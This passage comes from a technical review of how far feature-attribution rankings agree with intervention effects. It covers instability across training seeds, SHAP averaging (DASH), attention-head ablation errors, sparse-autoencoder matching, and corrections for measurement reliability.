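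"Faithful" here means agreement with the attribution scores, so a ranking could be faithful even if the scores had no relation to how the model works. But the proof works for any list of numbers, including intervention scores, so no single complete ranking can match the intervention scores in both P and Q either.

The theorem is hard to dispute if two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, because one fixed order cannot agree with both. The more substantial question is whether ordinary training produces such pairs of models. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does if the two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave their relation to everything else in the data unchanged. If the training procedure treats the features alike and never gives them exactly equal scores, each order must occur with probability ½.

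That argument covers random training sets as well as random seeds. In any one training set, chance will usually make one copy slightly more predictive, and models trained from every seed can use that same advantage. If only the seed varies, the order may therefore be far from 50/50. Correlated features may also differ in how well they predict the outcome. In a set of 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, and none was unstable. In synthetic credit data, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98, yet their order was the same in all 25 models.

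The type of model affects how much the scores of two correlated features, x₁ and x₂, differ. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, so once a tree has used x₁, less is left for x₂ to explain. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − r²) between the two features' scores, where r is their correlation. At r = 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but they measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. A random forest trains its trees independently, so some favour x₁ and others x₂, and the ratio approaches 1 as more trees are added.

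### Fifty models of the same tumour data

Caraker and colleagues measured instability on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, many of which describe the size of the same cell nuclei in different ways. They trained 50 gradient-boosted models from different seeds and computed SHAP scores for each. The flip rate of two features is the share of model pairs that rank them in opposite orders, so its maximum is about 50%. They called a pair of features unstable if its flip rate exceeded 10%.

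When the models used the same training and test data, 102 of the 435 pairs (23%) were unstable. The number rose to 162 (37%) when each seed also had its own split into training and test data. Caraker and colleagues attribute the extra 60 pairs to differences between the test sets, but a new split also changes the training data, so some of the increase may come from models that learned from different patients.

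The 10% threshold is low. On the shared data, a pair of features exceeds it if three of the 50 models disagree with the other 47. Some pairs are less stable than that. The largest perimeter and largest area of the nuclei, for example, have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48% across splits. Their average SHAP scores are nearly equal, at 0.94 and 0.90.

Retraining on the same data with a different seed doesn't always produce a different model. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the boosting software's random sampling of rows and features, it produced 50 identical models. Perfect agreement between the attributions of identical models isn't evidence of robustness.

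Caraker and colleagues also compared SHAP with permutation importance, an intervention that shuffles one feature's values between patients and measures how much worse the model performs. It was even less stable than SHAP, with 396 unstable pairs (91%) against 180 (41%) in the same experiment. This fits the view that the models themselves differ, but some of the instability is probably noise, because shuffling is random and many features have little effect on performance. They note that 97% of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, but with 91% of all pairs unstable under permutation importance, chance alone would produce almost the same overlap. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' flip rates is better evidence that the same pairs tend to be unstable under both methods.

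### Equal predictions from different types of model

Changing the type of model can alter the explanation more than changing the seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP scores from pairs of models that made the same prediction. ρ between the two models' scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. Agreement was strong between two tree-based models and much weaker between a tree-based model and a linear one. A linear model can't represent an effect that depends on two features together, so it spreads that effect over the features separately.

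Thackshanaramana reports a ρ of 1.000, with no variation, between two models of the same type trained on the same data. This may be because the two models were identical, for the same reason that the 50 boosted models were.

The paper also argues that two accurate tree-based models must converge to the same SHAP scores as the training data grows, because both converge to the same predictions. Exact copies of a feature are a counterexample. If x₁ always equals x₂, then P and Q make identical predictions on any amount of data, and so do tree-based models that split on one copy or the other. But versions of SHAP that replace one feature at a time evaluate the models on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, and the data don't constrain the models' predictions on those inputs.

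### Which random choices matter most

A training seed usually controls several random choices at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of them: the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each dataset, they trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of these varied, and another pool in which all three did. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then compared pairs of these networks, measuring the top-k overlap between their attributions on inputs that both classified alike.

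On three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights generally lowered the overlap most, and varying everything had a similar effect. Overlap was higher among networks that differed only in data order or dropout. On two image datasets, the differences between the pools were small.

Occlusion, one of the four scoring methods in the study, is an intervention because it covers part of the input and measures the change in output. It showed the same general pattern as the other three methods, which are based on gradients or propagation. This suggests that networks with different initial weights really depend on different features. Apicella and colleagues don't correlate occlusion with the other scores within each network, so their results don't establish how faithful those scores were.

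The difference between the results on tables and images is harder to interpret, because the tabular networks were small and fully connected while the image networks were convolutional. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance overlap is more likely on images, where the top 10% contains about 307 values instead of a handful. But the overlap expected by chance is 10% for any number of features, and having more features only makes the overlap less variable.

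Fine-tuned language models can be more consistent across seeds, perhaps partly because they usually start from the same pretrained weights. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews from five seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. They found that 14.5% of the pairs of neighbouring words were unstable. When they instead imitated retraining by adding random noise to the original model's attention weights, 88% of the pairs were unstable, so the noise was a poor substitute for retraining.

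### Model seeds and explainer seeds

Some attribution methods also use randomness. SHAP may sample combinations of features or background examples, and a search for a counterfactual may start from a random point. The explainer seed controls these choices, so changing it can give different scores for the same model.

Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, compared training seeds with explainer seeds for networks that use a student's clicks to predict whether they will pass an online course. The counterfactual explainer searched for a small change in the student's behaviour that would change the prediction, and scored each feature by its part in that change. Swamy trained five networks from different seeds for each course, then explained the most accurate one with five explainer seeds. Each comparison covered 100 students per course.

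Changing the model seed altered the importance scores much more than changing the explainer seed, which had almost no effect in two of the four main courses. In a signal processing course, time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0 in one network and 0.34 in another. The five networks had nearly the same accuracy, but a student would have received different advice from each. Since the search tests its proposed changes on the network, much of this variation probably reflects real differences between the networks in what would change their predictions.

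The result doesn't extend to LIME or SHAP, for which Swamy found that both kinds of seed caused considerable variation. LIME kept only ten features for each student, so a small change in the scores could move a feature in or out of the explanation.

Using more samples can often reduce explainer noise. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times with different random backgrounds. With 50 background examples, 11% of the feature pairs were unstable, and with 200 examples, 4% were. Across 20 networks trained from different seeds, 87% of pairs were unstable. The average flip rate was 3% for different backgrounds of 50 examples and 28% for different networks. Without ties, these rates correspond to an average τ of 0.94 between two backgrounds and 0.44 between two networks.

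A study that compares attribution methods across retrained models should also rerun each method on a single model. Otherwise, sampling noise may look like a difference between models.

### A case in which rankings were fairly stable

Attribution rankings can stay similar after retraining even when there are thousands of correlated features. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the activity of 6,941 genes to recognise blood cells exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. For each of five training seeds, they ranked the genes by average absolute attribution over held-out cells.

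To measure stability, they expressed each gene's rank as a fraction of the list and computed its standard deviation across the seeds. The median standard deviation was between 0.05 and 0.19, depending on the attribution method and gene group. Unrelated rankings would give 0.278. For Integrated Gradients, most values were near 0.10, which corresponds to a ρ of very roughly 0.87 between two seeds. The least stable combination of method and gene group, at 0.19, corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5.

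A standard deviation of 0.10 is still about 700 places in a list of this length. Two neighbouring genes could easily swap places, but a gene near the top would seldom fall to the middle. The ranking is good enough for choosing a few hundred genes to study, but not for deciding which of two similarly ranked genes matters more.

Michiels and colleagues don't test why the rankings were this stable. Averaging over many cells probably helped. Training can also narrow the range of solutions that different seeds reach. Suppose training penalises the sum of squared weights. In P, weights of 3 and 1 on the two copies give a penalty of 9 + 1 = 10, whereas weights of 2 and 2 give a penalty of 8 and almost the same predictions. Models trained from different seeds would then all tend towards equal weights. The gene network was trained with a weak penalty of this kind.

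Grouping similar features is another way to make a ranking more stable. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) average attributions within image regions and take each region's median rank over a test set. They correlate these rankings between models trained for different purposes and report that the correlations are stable across seeds. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, and scoring them together avoids ranking one above another. In the example with P and Q, the two height measurements would form a group with a score of 4, which ranks above x₃ in both models.

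Stability across seeds is not, by itself, evidence of faithfulness. Ranking the genes alphabetically would give a ρ of 1 between any two seeds without using any information about the network.

### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

The components so far have been input features, such as genes, which stay the same when someone retrains the model. Components inside a network generally don't correspond from one training run to the next. For example, head 5 in layer 7 of one transformer has no special relation to head 5 in layer 7 of another that started from different initial weights.

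Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have this problem even when the language model stays fixed. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds learn partly different features, and the features they share appear in different orders. Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the candidate seed, which doesn't test for this.

Correlating features by their position in the list would be meaningless. Suppose three features have effects of 5, 3 and 1 in one SAE, and a second SAE has the same features in a different order, with effects of 1, 5 and 3. Correlating the two lists in their original order gives a ρ of −0.5, but matching each feature with its counterpart first gives a ρ of 1.

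Researchers can match features by the cosine similarity of their directions if both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model. If the language model has also been retrained, its internal coordinates may differ, so the directions are no longer comparable. Researchers can then run both models on the same texts and match features that are active on the same tokens. The matching shouldn't use attribution or intervention scores, because pairing features with similar scores would produce the agreement that the correlation is supposed to test.

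Some features will have no good match. One SAE might have a single feature for negative opinions, while another has separate features for complaints about acting and complaints about plot. Ablating either narrower feature would probably have a smaller effect than ablating the broad one, even though both SAEs describe the same model. Forcing a one-to-one match would misrepresent this split, and dropping the unmatched features leaves only those that both SAEs learned. If 40% of features have a close match, a ρ of 0.9 among them doesn't describe the other 60%. The share of matched features should therefore be reported with the correlation.

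Matching also makes the three comparisons from the start of this section possible. For features of the same language model, low agreement between matched interventions would mean that features with similar directions have different effects when edited. That can happen because an SAE's direction and activation for a feature depend partly on the other features it has learned.

### Averaging explanations over models

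Caraker and colleagues propose giving up complete rankings. Their method, DASH, averages each feature's absolute SHAP scores over many models trained from different seeds and reports ties between features it can't separate.

Let Δ be the average difference between two features' scores across models, and σ the standard deviation of that difference. Averaging over M independently trained models reduces the standard deviation to σ/√M. To have a 5% chance or less of putting the two features in the wrong order, we need

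M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

For the perimeter and area of the nuclei, Δ/σ was about 0.15, so the formula requires about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues report that the flip rate for this pair fell from 45% with single models to 30% with averages of 25 and to 0% with averages of 50. But they trained only 50 models, so any two averages of 50 used the same models and had to agree. By their formula, averages over two fresh sets of 50 would disagree about a quarter of the time.

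If two features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. Averaging makes the gap between their scores smaller, but each is still equally likely to score higher. A stable result therefore needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error, σ/√M, and treat the features as tied if the ratio is below 1.96.

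Averaging works well when some features are clearly more important than others across the whole population of models, but the result may not describe any of those models. In the example at the start, the average scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 2 and 2.5, so x₃ ranks first, although it ranks second in both P and Q. The rank correlation ρ between the averaged scores and each model's intervention scores is 0.

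The averaged scores do describe a third model, the one that averages the predictions of P and Q:

(P + Q)/2 = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2.5x₃

If someone uses this combined model, the average is the right explanation of it. This also holds for nonlinear models when the averaged scores are signed intervention effects, because the effect on an average of outputs is the average of the effects. It doesn't hold for absolute scores, because opposite effects in two models cancel out in the combined output but their absolute values don't cancel out in the average. DASH averages absolute scores and leaves the original model in use, so its ranking is best read as a summary of what models of this kind tend to rely on.

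This matters for the lender in the earlier section, who must tell applicants why they were rejected. Caraker and colleagues simulated loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason depended on which model was used to explain the decision. DASH gave each applicant one stable answer, as any single average would. But the averaged reason may not be the one that mattered most in the model that rejected the applicant.

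Apicella and colleagues advise reporting an average attribution with its standard deviation across models, or with how often each feature appears in the top k. In the example, the standard deviation across the two models is 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 0 for x₃, so a reader can see that the models disagree about the two height measurements. To explain a model already in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own SHAP scores, with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

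## What a low or negative correlation implies for trust

A paper might report a low rank correlation between attribution and intervention scores and conclude that the explanation is unfaithful. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The intervention is a sound measure of how much each component matters.
2. The attribution method and the intervention measure the same quantity.
3. Both sets of scores are reliable, so repeating the measurement would give nearly the same rankings.
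4. The reader needs the whole ranking and not just the top of it.

A low correlation is strong evidence against the explanation if all four conditions hold. If any of them fails, the correlation can be low even though the explanation is good enough for its purpose.

### The intervention as a reference

A coding error can make the reference intervention scores wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes such an error in existing code for removing attention heads in GPT-2 small. Each layer has 12 heads, whose outputs are mixed by a shared weight matrix. The code zeroed a twelfth of the numbers after this mixing, so it removed a little of every head instead of all of one head. On a task of completing a repeated four-word sequence, the effects measured with the faulty and correct code had a ρ of 0.11 across 144 heads, and the two top-five lists shared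 no heads. An attribution method that ranked the heads perfectly would therefore have scored 0.11 against the faulty version. Huang's corrected code includes tests that the ablation changes only the intended head's values and that the original output returns afterwards.

The readout must also be able to change under ablation. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, though one could still lower the log-probability of the right answer.

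Even a correct ablation may put the model in a state it never reaches on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes harmless cases from harmful ones. If the next layer depends only on the sum of two activations, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 doesn't affect that layer, however unusual the new values are. But suppose a later unit computes ReLU(x − 10) and x never exceeds 8 on real inputs. A patch that sets x to 12 activates this unit, so the measured effect includes a computation the model doesn't normally perform.

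Repeating the test with another kind of ablation helps detect such problems. Li and Subramani reran their main experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for an activation. If two kinds of ablation give different rankings, no attribution method can match both. For example, if the two rankings have a correlation of only ρ = 0.2, a method that correlates at 0.9 with one cannot exceed 0.61 with the other.

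Removal also understates a component's importance if backups take over only once it is gone. By contrast, the opposing units that Ahmad and colleagues found already act in the intact model, so a small removal effect correctly reflects the component's net influence.

### Scores with different targets

Some low correlations come from comparing scores that measure different things. For example, Nadaf's direct-contribution scores leave out effects that pass through later layers, and Xie and Al-Moubayed's SHAP scores describe a probe instead of GPT-2.

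Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked learned features by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's output. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

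A researcher can test for a mismatch by intervening on whatever the attribution describes. For SHAP scores of a probe, this means changing the probe's inputs. For direct contributions, it means patching a component while holding all later components at their original values. If the method does well on this test and badly on the ordinary one, its calculations are correct but describe something other than what the ordinary test measures. The low correlation is then not evidence against the method, but it still counts against a paper that presents the scores as importance in the language model.

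Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons faithfulness tests disagree: different concepts of faithfulness, different choices about what an explanation claims, and errors in measuring an agreed quantity. More precise measurement can fix only the last.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Suppose each measured score is a true score plus a random error, with a = A + e for attribution and s = S + u for the effect. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they don't change the covariance of a and s on average, but they do increase the variance of each. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from true differences:

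Rₐ = var(A) / var(a)  Rₛ = var(S) / var(s)

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations then gives

observed r = true r × √(Rₐ × Rₛ)

With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.30 = 0.44. Even a perfect attribution method would reach only 0.55.

Most of the error here comes from the choice of inputs, so the correction applies to claims about a whole task. It isn't a reason to discount a low ρ on a single text unless the attribution method or the intervention is random.

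**Split halves.** To estimate reliability, a researcher divides the inputs at random into two halves, averages each component's scores within each half, and correlates the two lists across components. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) describes the same procedure for questionnaires. The result, r, is the reliability of half the data. Averaging over twice as many inputs halves the error variance, so the reliability of the full data is

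R = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Half-sample correlations of 0.33 and 0.43 would give the reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 in the example. A single split may be unrepresentative, so *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used 1,000 splits. Prompts built from one template should stay in the same half if the claim is meant to cover new templates.

Basavaraj and Kumar applied this method to attention heads in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026). They scored each head by how closely its output at a token aligned with the head's value vector for that token, the information the head would copy from it. They then removed the aligned part of the output and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The scores were almost perfectly reliable, with a split-half ρ above 0.99, but the measured effects were not.

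| Model | Split-half ρ of effects | Observed ρ between score and effect | Corrected ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.53 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Basavaraj and Kumar call the corrected values a diagnostic because they divided full-sample correlations by half-sample reliabilities, which corrects too much. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the reliabilities first would give about 0.19 for Pythia-160M instead of 0.23. In Pythia-410M, the effects were reliable enough to show a strong relation, so noise doesn't explain the near-zero correlation.

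Both formulas are only approximate for rank correlations. With normally distributed scores, the formula for the observed correlation is off by less than 0.01 in the example above. The Spearman–Brown formula can be much further off. Suppose 10 of 100 components have large, distinct effects and the other 90 have none, so tiny errors decide the order of the 90. Scores from two halves of the data would have a ρ of about 0.27, and the formula would predict a reliability of 0.43 for the full data. The reliability would actually stay at 0.27, because the order of the 90 remains random however many inputs the researcher adds.

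Correlations corrected for measurement error also vary a lot. In a simulation of psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* obtained corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) provides a way to calculate confidence intervals for corrected correlations. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* (Schumacker) repeats earlier advice not to use them in significance tests or as a substitute for precise measurement. A paper should therefore report the uncorrected value as well.

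*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* points out that errors can also raise a correlation when they are related. This can happen if both lists of scores come from the same prompts, because a sample that happens to contain many prompts on which a head matters raises both of that head's scores. To avoid this, a researcher can split the prompts in half, correlate attributions from one half with effects from the other, and divide by the square root of the product of the two half-sample reliabilities. Using half-sample reliabilities also makes the Spearman–Brown formula unnecessary. A study of yeast, *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, used a similar correction with repeated measurements.

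### Whole rankings and short lists

A low ρ across all components may not matter to someone who needs only the most important ones, as the results for Llama-3.1-70B showed. Im and colleagues found lower correlations when they included every token in a text. They suspected that noise had more influence because most tokens had attribution scores close to zero.

To test this suspicion, a researcher can split the data in half and check whether the measured effects of the components with low attribution scores have the same order in both halves. If the orders differ, the data contain no dependable order for an attribution method to recover. If they match, the method has missed real differences and is not reliable for choosing between two of those components.

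### What can make a correlation negative

Unrelated errors pull a correlation towards zero but don't reverse its sign on average. A clearly negative value therefore needs another explanation.

A negative correlation may be due to chance. To check, a researcher can shuffle one list of scores thousands of times and count how often an equally negative ρ appears, then repeat the measurement on new inputs and components. The slightly negative ρ from Xie and Al-Moubayed's first 20 features would have failed both checks.

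The ρ between signed scores may also be negative because the two lists use opposite sign conventions. Ablating a component with an obvious role, such as the only positive word in a review, shows whether both scores have the expected sign. Opposite sign conventions can't cause a negative ρ between absolute values, but the code could have done so by ranking one list from largest to smallest and the other from smallest to largest.

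The choice of components can also produce a negative correlation, particularly if the researcher kept only those that scored highly on either attribution or intervention. Repeating the test on a random sample of components would show whether the selection was the cause.

A third variable, such as layer depth, may push attribution and intervention scores in opposite directions.

| Layer | Attributions | Effects |
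|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Late | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer ρ is 1, but across all six components it is −0.54. One check is to compute ρ separately in each layer. Another is partial correlation, which removes the part of the relation that a third variable z can account for:

partial ρ = (ρₐₛ − ρₐz ρₛz) / √( (1 − ρₐz²)(1 − ρₛz²) )

Layer has a correlation of 0.88 with the attribution ranks and −0.88 with the effect ranks. Controlling for layer changes the correlation between attribution and effect ranks from −0.54 to (−0.54 + 0.77)/(1 − 0.77) = 1. This result would support using the attributions to choose a component within a layer, but they would still mislead someone choosing which layer to edit.

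Pooling heads from different layers can also hide a negative relation within one layer. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) linked a text-copying score to head importance across 192 heads in Gemma 4 31B. Among the 32 heads of one layer, however, removing higher-scoring heads did less harm. The paper recorded harm as a negative change, so this negative relation appears as a positive ρ of +0.37.

If the two scores have different targets, the correlation should turn positive when the researcher intervenes on the attribution's own target.

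The remaining possibility is that the attribution method really ranks components backwards. In that case, the negative ρ should recur on new inputs, with other ablations, in a random sample of components, and within layers. Removing the lowest-ranked components should also change the output more than removing random ones. Taken at face value, such a ranking would mislead a reader more than a random one would. But it still contains information, because reversing it would predict the effects, which isn't true of a ranking with ρ near zero.

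### Why a high correlation is not enough

Two scores can agree because both depend on something simpler. For example, the size of gradient times input and the effect of zero ablation both tend to grow with a component's activation. Suppose each score is the size of the activation multiplied by another factor, and the two other factors are unrelated. If the log of the activation size has three times the variance of the log of either factor, the correlation between the logs of the two scores is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and this could happen even if the gradient contained no information about the effects.

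A partial correlation that controls for activation size detects this. Each score has a correlation of 0.87 with activation size, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.75 with each other, so the partial correlation is about zero because 0.75 − 0.87² is about zero. But the control works only if activation size is measured reliably. If the measurements had a reliability of 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.47, and the attribution method would seem to add information beyond activation size.

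Ranking the components by activation size alone is simpler, and in this example it would predict the effects better than the attribution method does, at 0.87 against 0.75. The attribution method would then add nothing to a measurement that takes less computation, though this wouldn't make its ranking wrong, since activation size may be a real reason why a component matters. On one of Im and colleagues' two models, for example, ranking the edits by size alone gave much of the agreement that Integrated Gradients did.

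Basavaraj and Kumar built a baseline for their alignment score by measuring how closely each head's output aligned with the value vector of a random earlier token. This baseline accounted for 48% to 63% of the original alignment across nine models, so about half of the score was not specific to the token. Subtracting it lowered the score's ρ with the measured effects from 0.46 to 0.28 in GPT-2 but raised it from −0.03 to 0.25 in Pythia-410M.

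The choice of baseline can determine the result. In *Borrowed Geometry*, removing one head did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similar activation sizes, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with similarly large output weights. A researcher who controlled only for activation size would have greatly overestimated how unusual that head was.

### Evidence for three uses

Shortlisting components for further tests requires the least evidence. A low ρ is acceptable if the top of the ranking contains most of the important components. Even when ρ is high, the attribution method offers no advantage if activation size gives an equally good shortlist. A negative ρ should be explained before anyone shortlists from the top of the ranking. The most direct test is to select components on one set of inputs and measure their effects on another. Guo and colleagues did this for four pairs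 of language models and sparse autoencoders, and found that features chosen by gradients had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlations, rank tests or probe weights. This test can't show how many important features the gradients missed.

Claiming that a component causes a behaviour requires intervening on that component, as Nadaf advised in *reward-lens*. A high correlation across other components makes a large effect more likely but doesn't establish one. A low or negative correlation doesn't weaken a sound measurement of a single component's effect.

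The controls determine how strong the causal claim can be. Huang selected five heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the rest. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. This supports the claim that these heads affect copying, but it doesn't show that they are specific to copying, because removing them also affected arithmetic. The difference in effect between the two tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274).

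Showing that no other component matters is much harder, and even a ρ of 1 between attribution scores and single-removal effects is not enough. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup component can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as an irrelevant one, yet become important once the main components are removed. Any score based only on those measurements must be the same for both.

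To support such a claim, a researcher needs to ablate everything outside the proposed set at once and check that the behaviour survives. They should also ablate the set itself and check that the behaviour disappears. If it doesn't, something outside the set can produce it. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues added the backups they found to the known circuit for the names task. This lowered their measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so the enlarged circuit was still incomplete.

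Testing a random sample of the components outside the set gives only a weak guarantee. If none of 300 sampled components has a noticeable effect, up to about 1% of the rest could still have one, at 95% confidence. Among the 32,768 features of Xie and Al-Moubayed's sparse autoencoder, that could be over 300 features. This calculation also doesn't account for backups, whose effects appear only in combination.

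### Published advice on reporting

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, such as the baseline input and what counts as removing a feature. Shanklin and colleagues, who focus on the evaluation, want researchers to state which altered inputs they compare, how they judge each comparison and how they combine the results, and to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. This asks more of researchers, since they could complete a checklist without explaining why the test suits its users.

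Barez and colleagues propose the broadest protocol. Researchers would report results on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people, including unfavourable results, and compare against random sets of components of the same size. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that this may take too many resources in large studies. Huang's narrower requirements are a check that the code removes what it is meant to remove, a readout that isn't already near its minimum or maximum, and matched controls on new data. These requirements would expose the misplaced ablation, which would not show up in a careful description of the intended method.

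Basavaraj and Kumar add that researchers should measure the reliability of the effects before interpreting any correlation. They call effects reliable if the split-half ρ is at least 0.6 and unresolvable if it is below 0.3. Barez and colleagues warn that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis, and the Pythia-160M result supports this warning. Its split-half ρ was 0.42 with 64 documents per half. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts about 0.59 with 128 per half, which is almost enough to count as reliable, even though the model and the intervention would be the same. Reporting the reliability itself, together with the number of inputs, is more informative than reporting the category.
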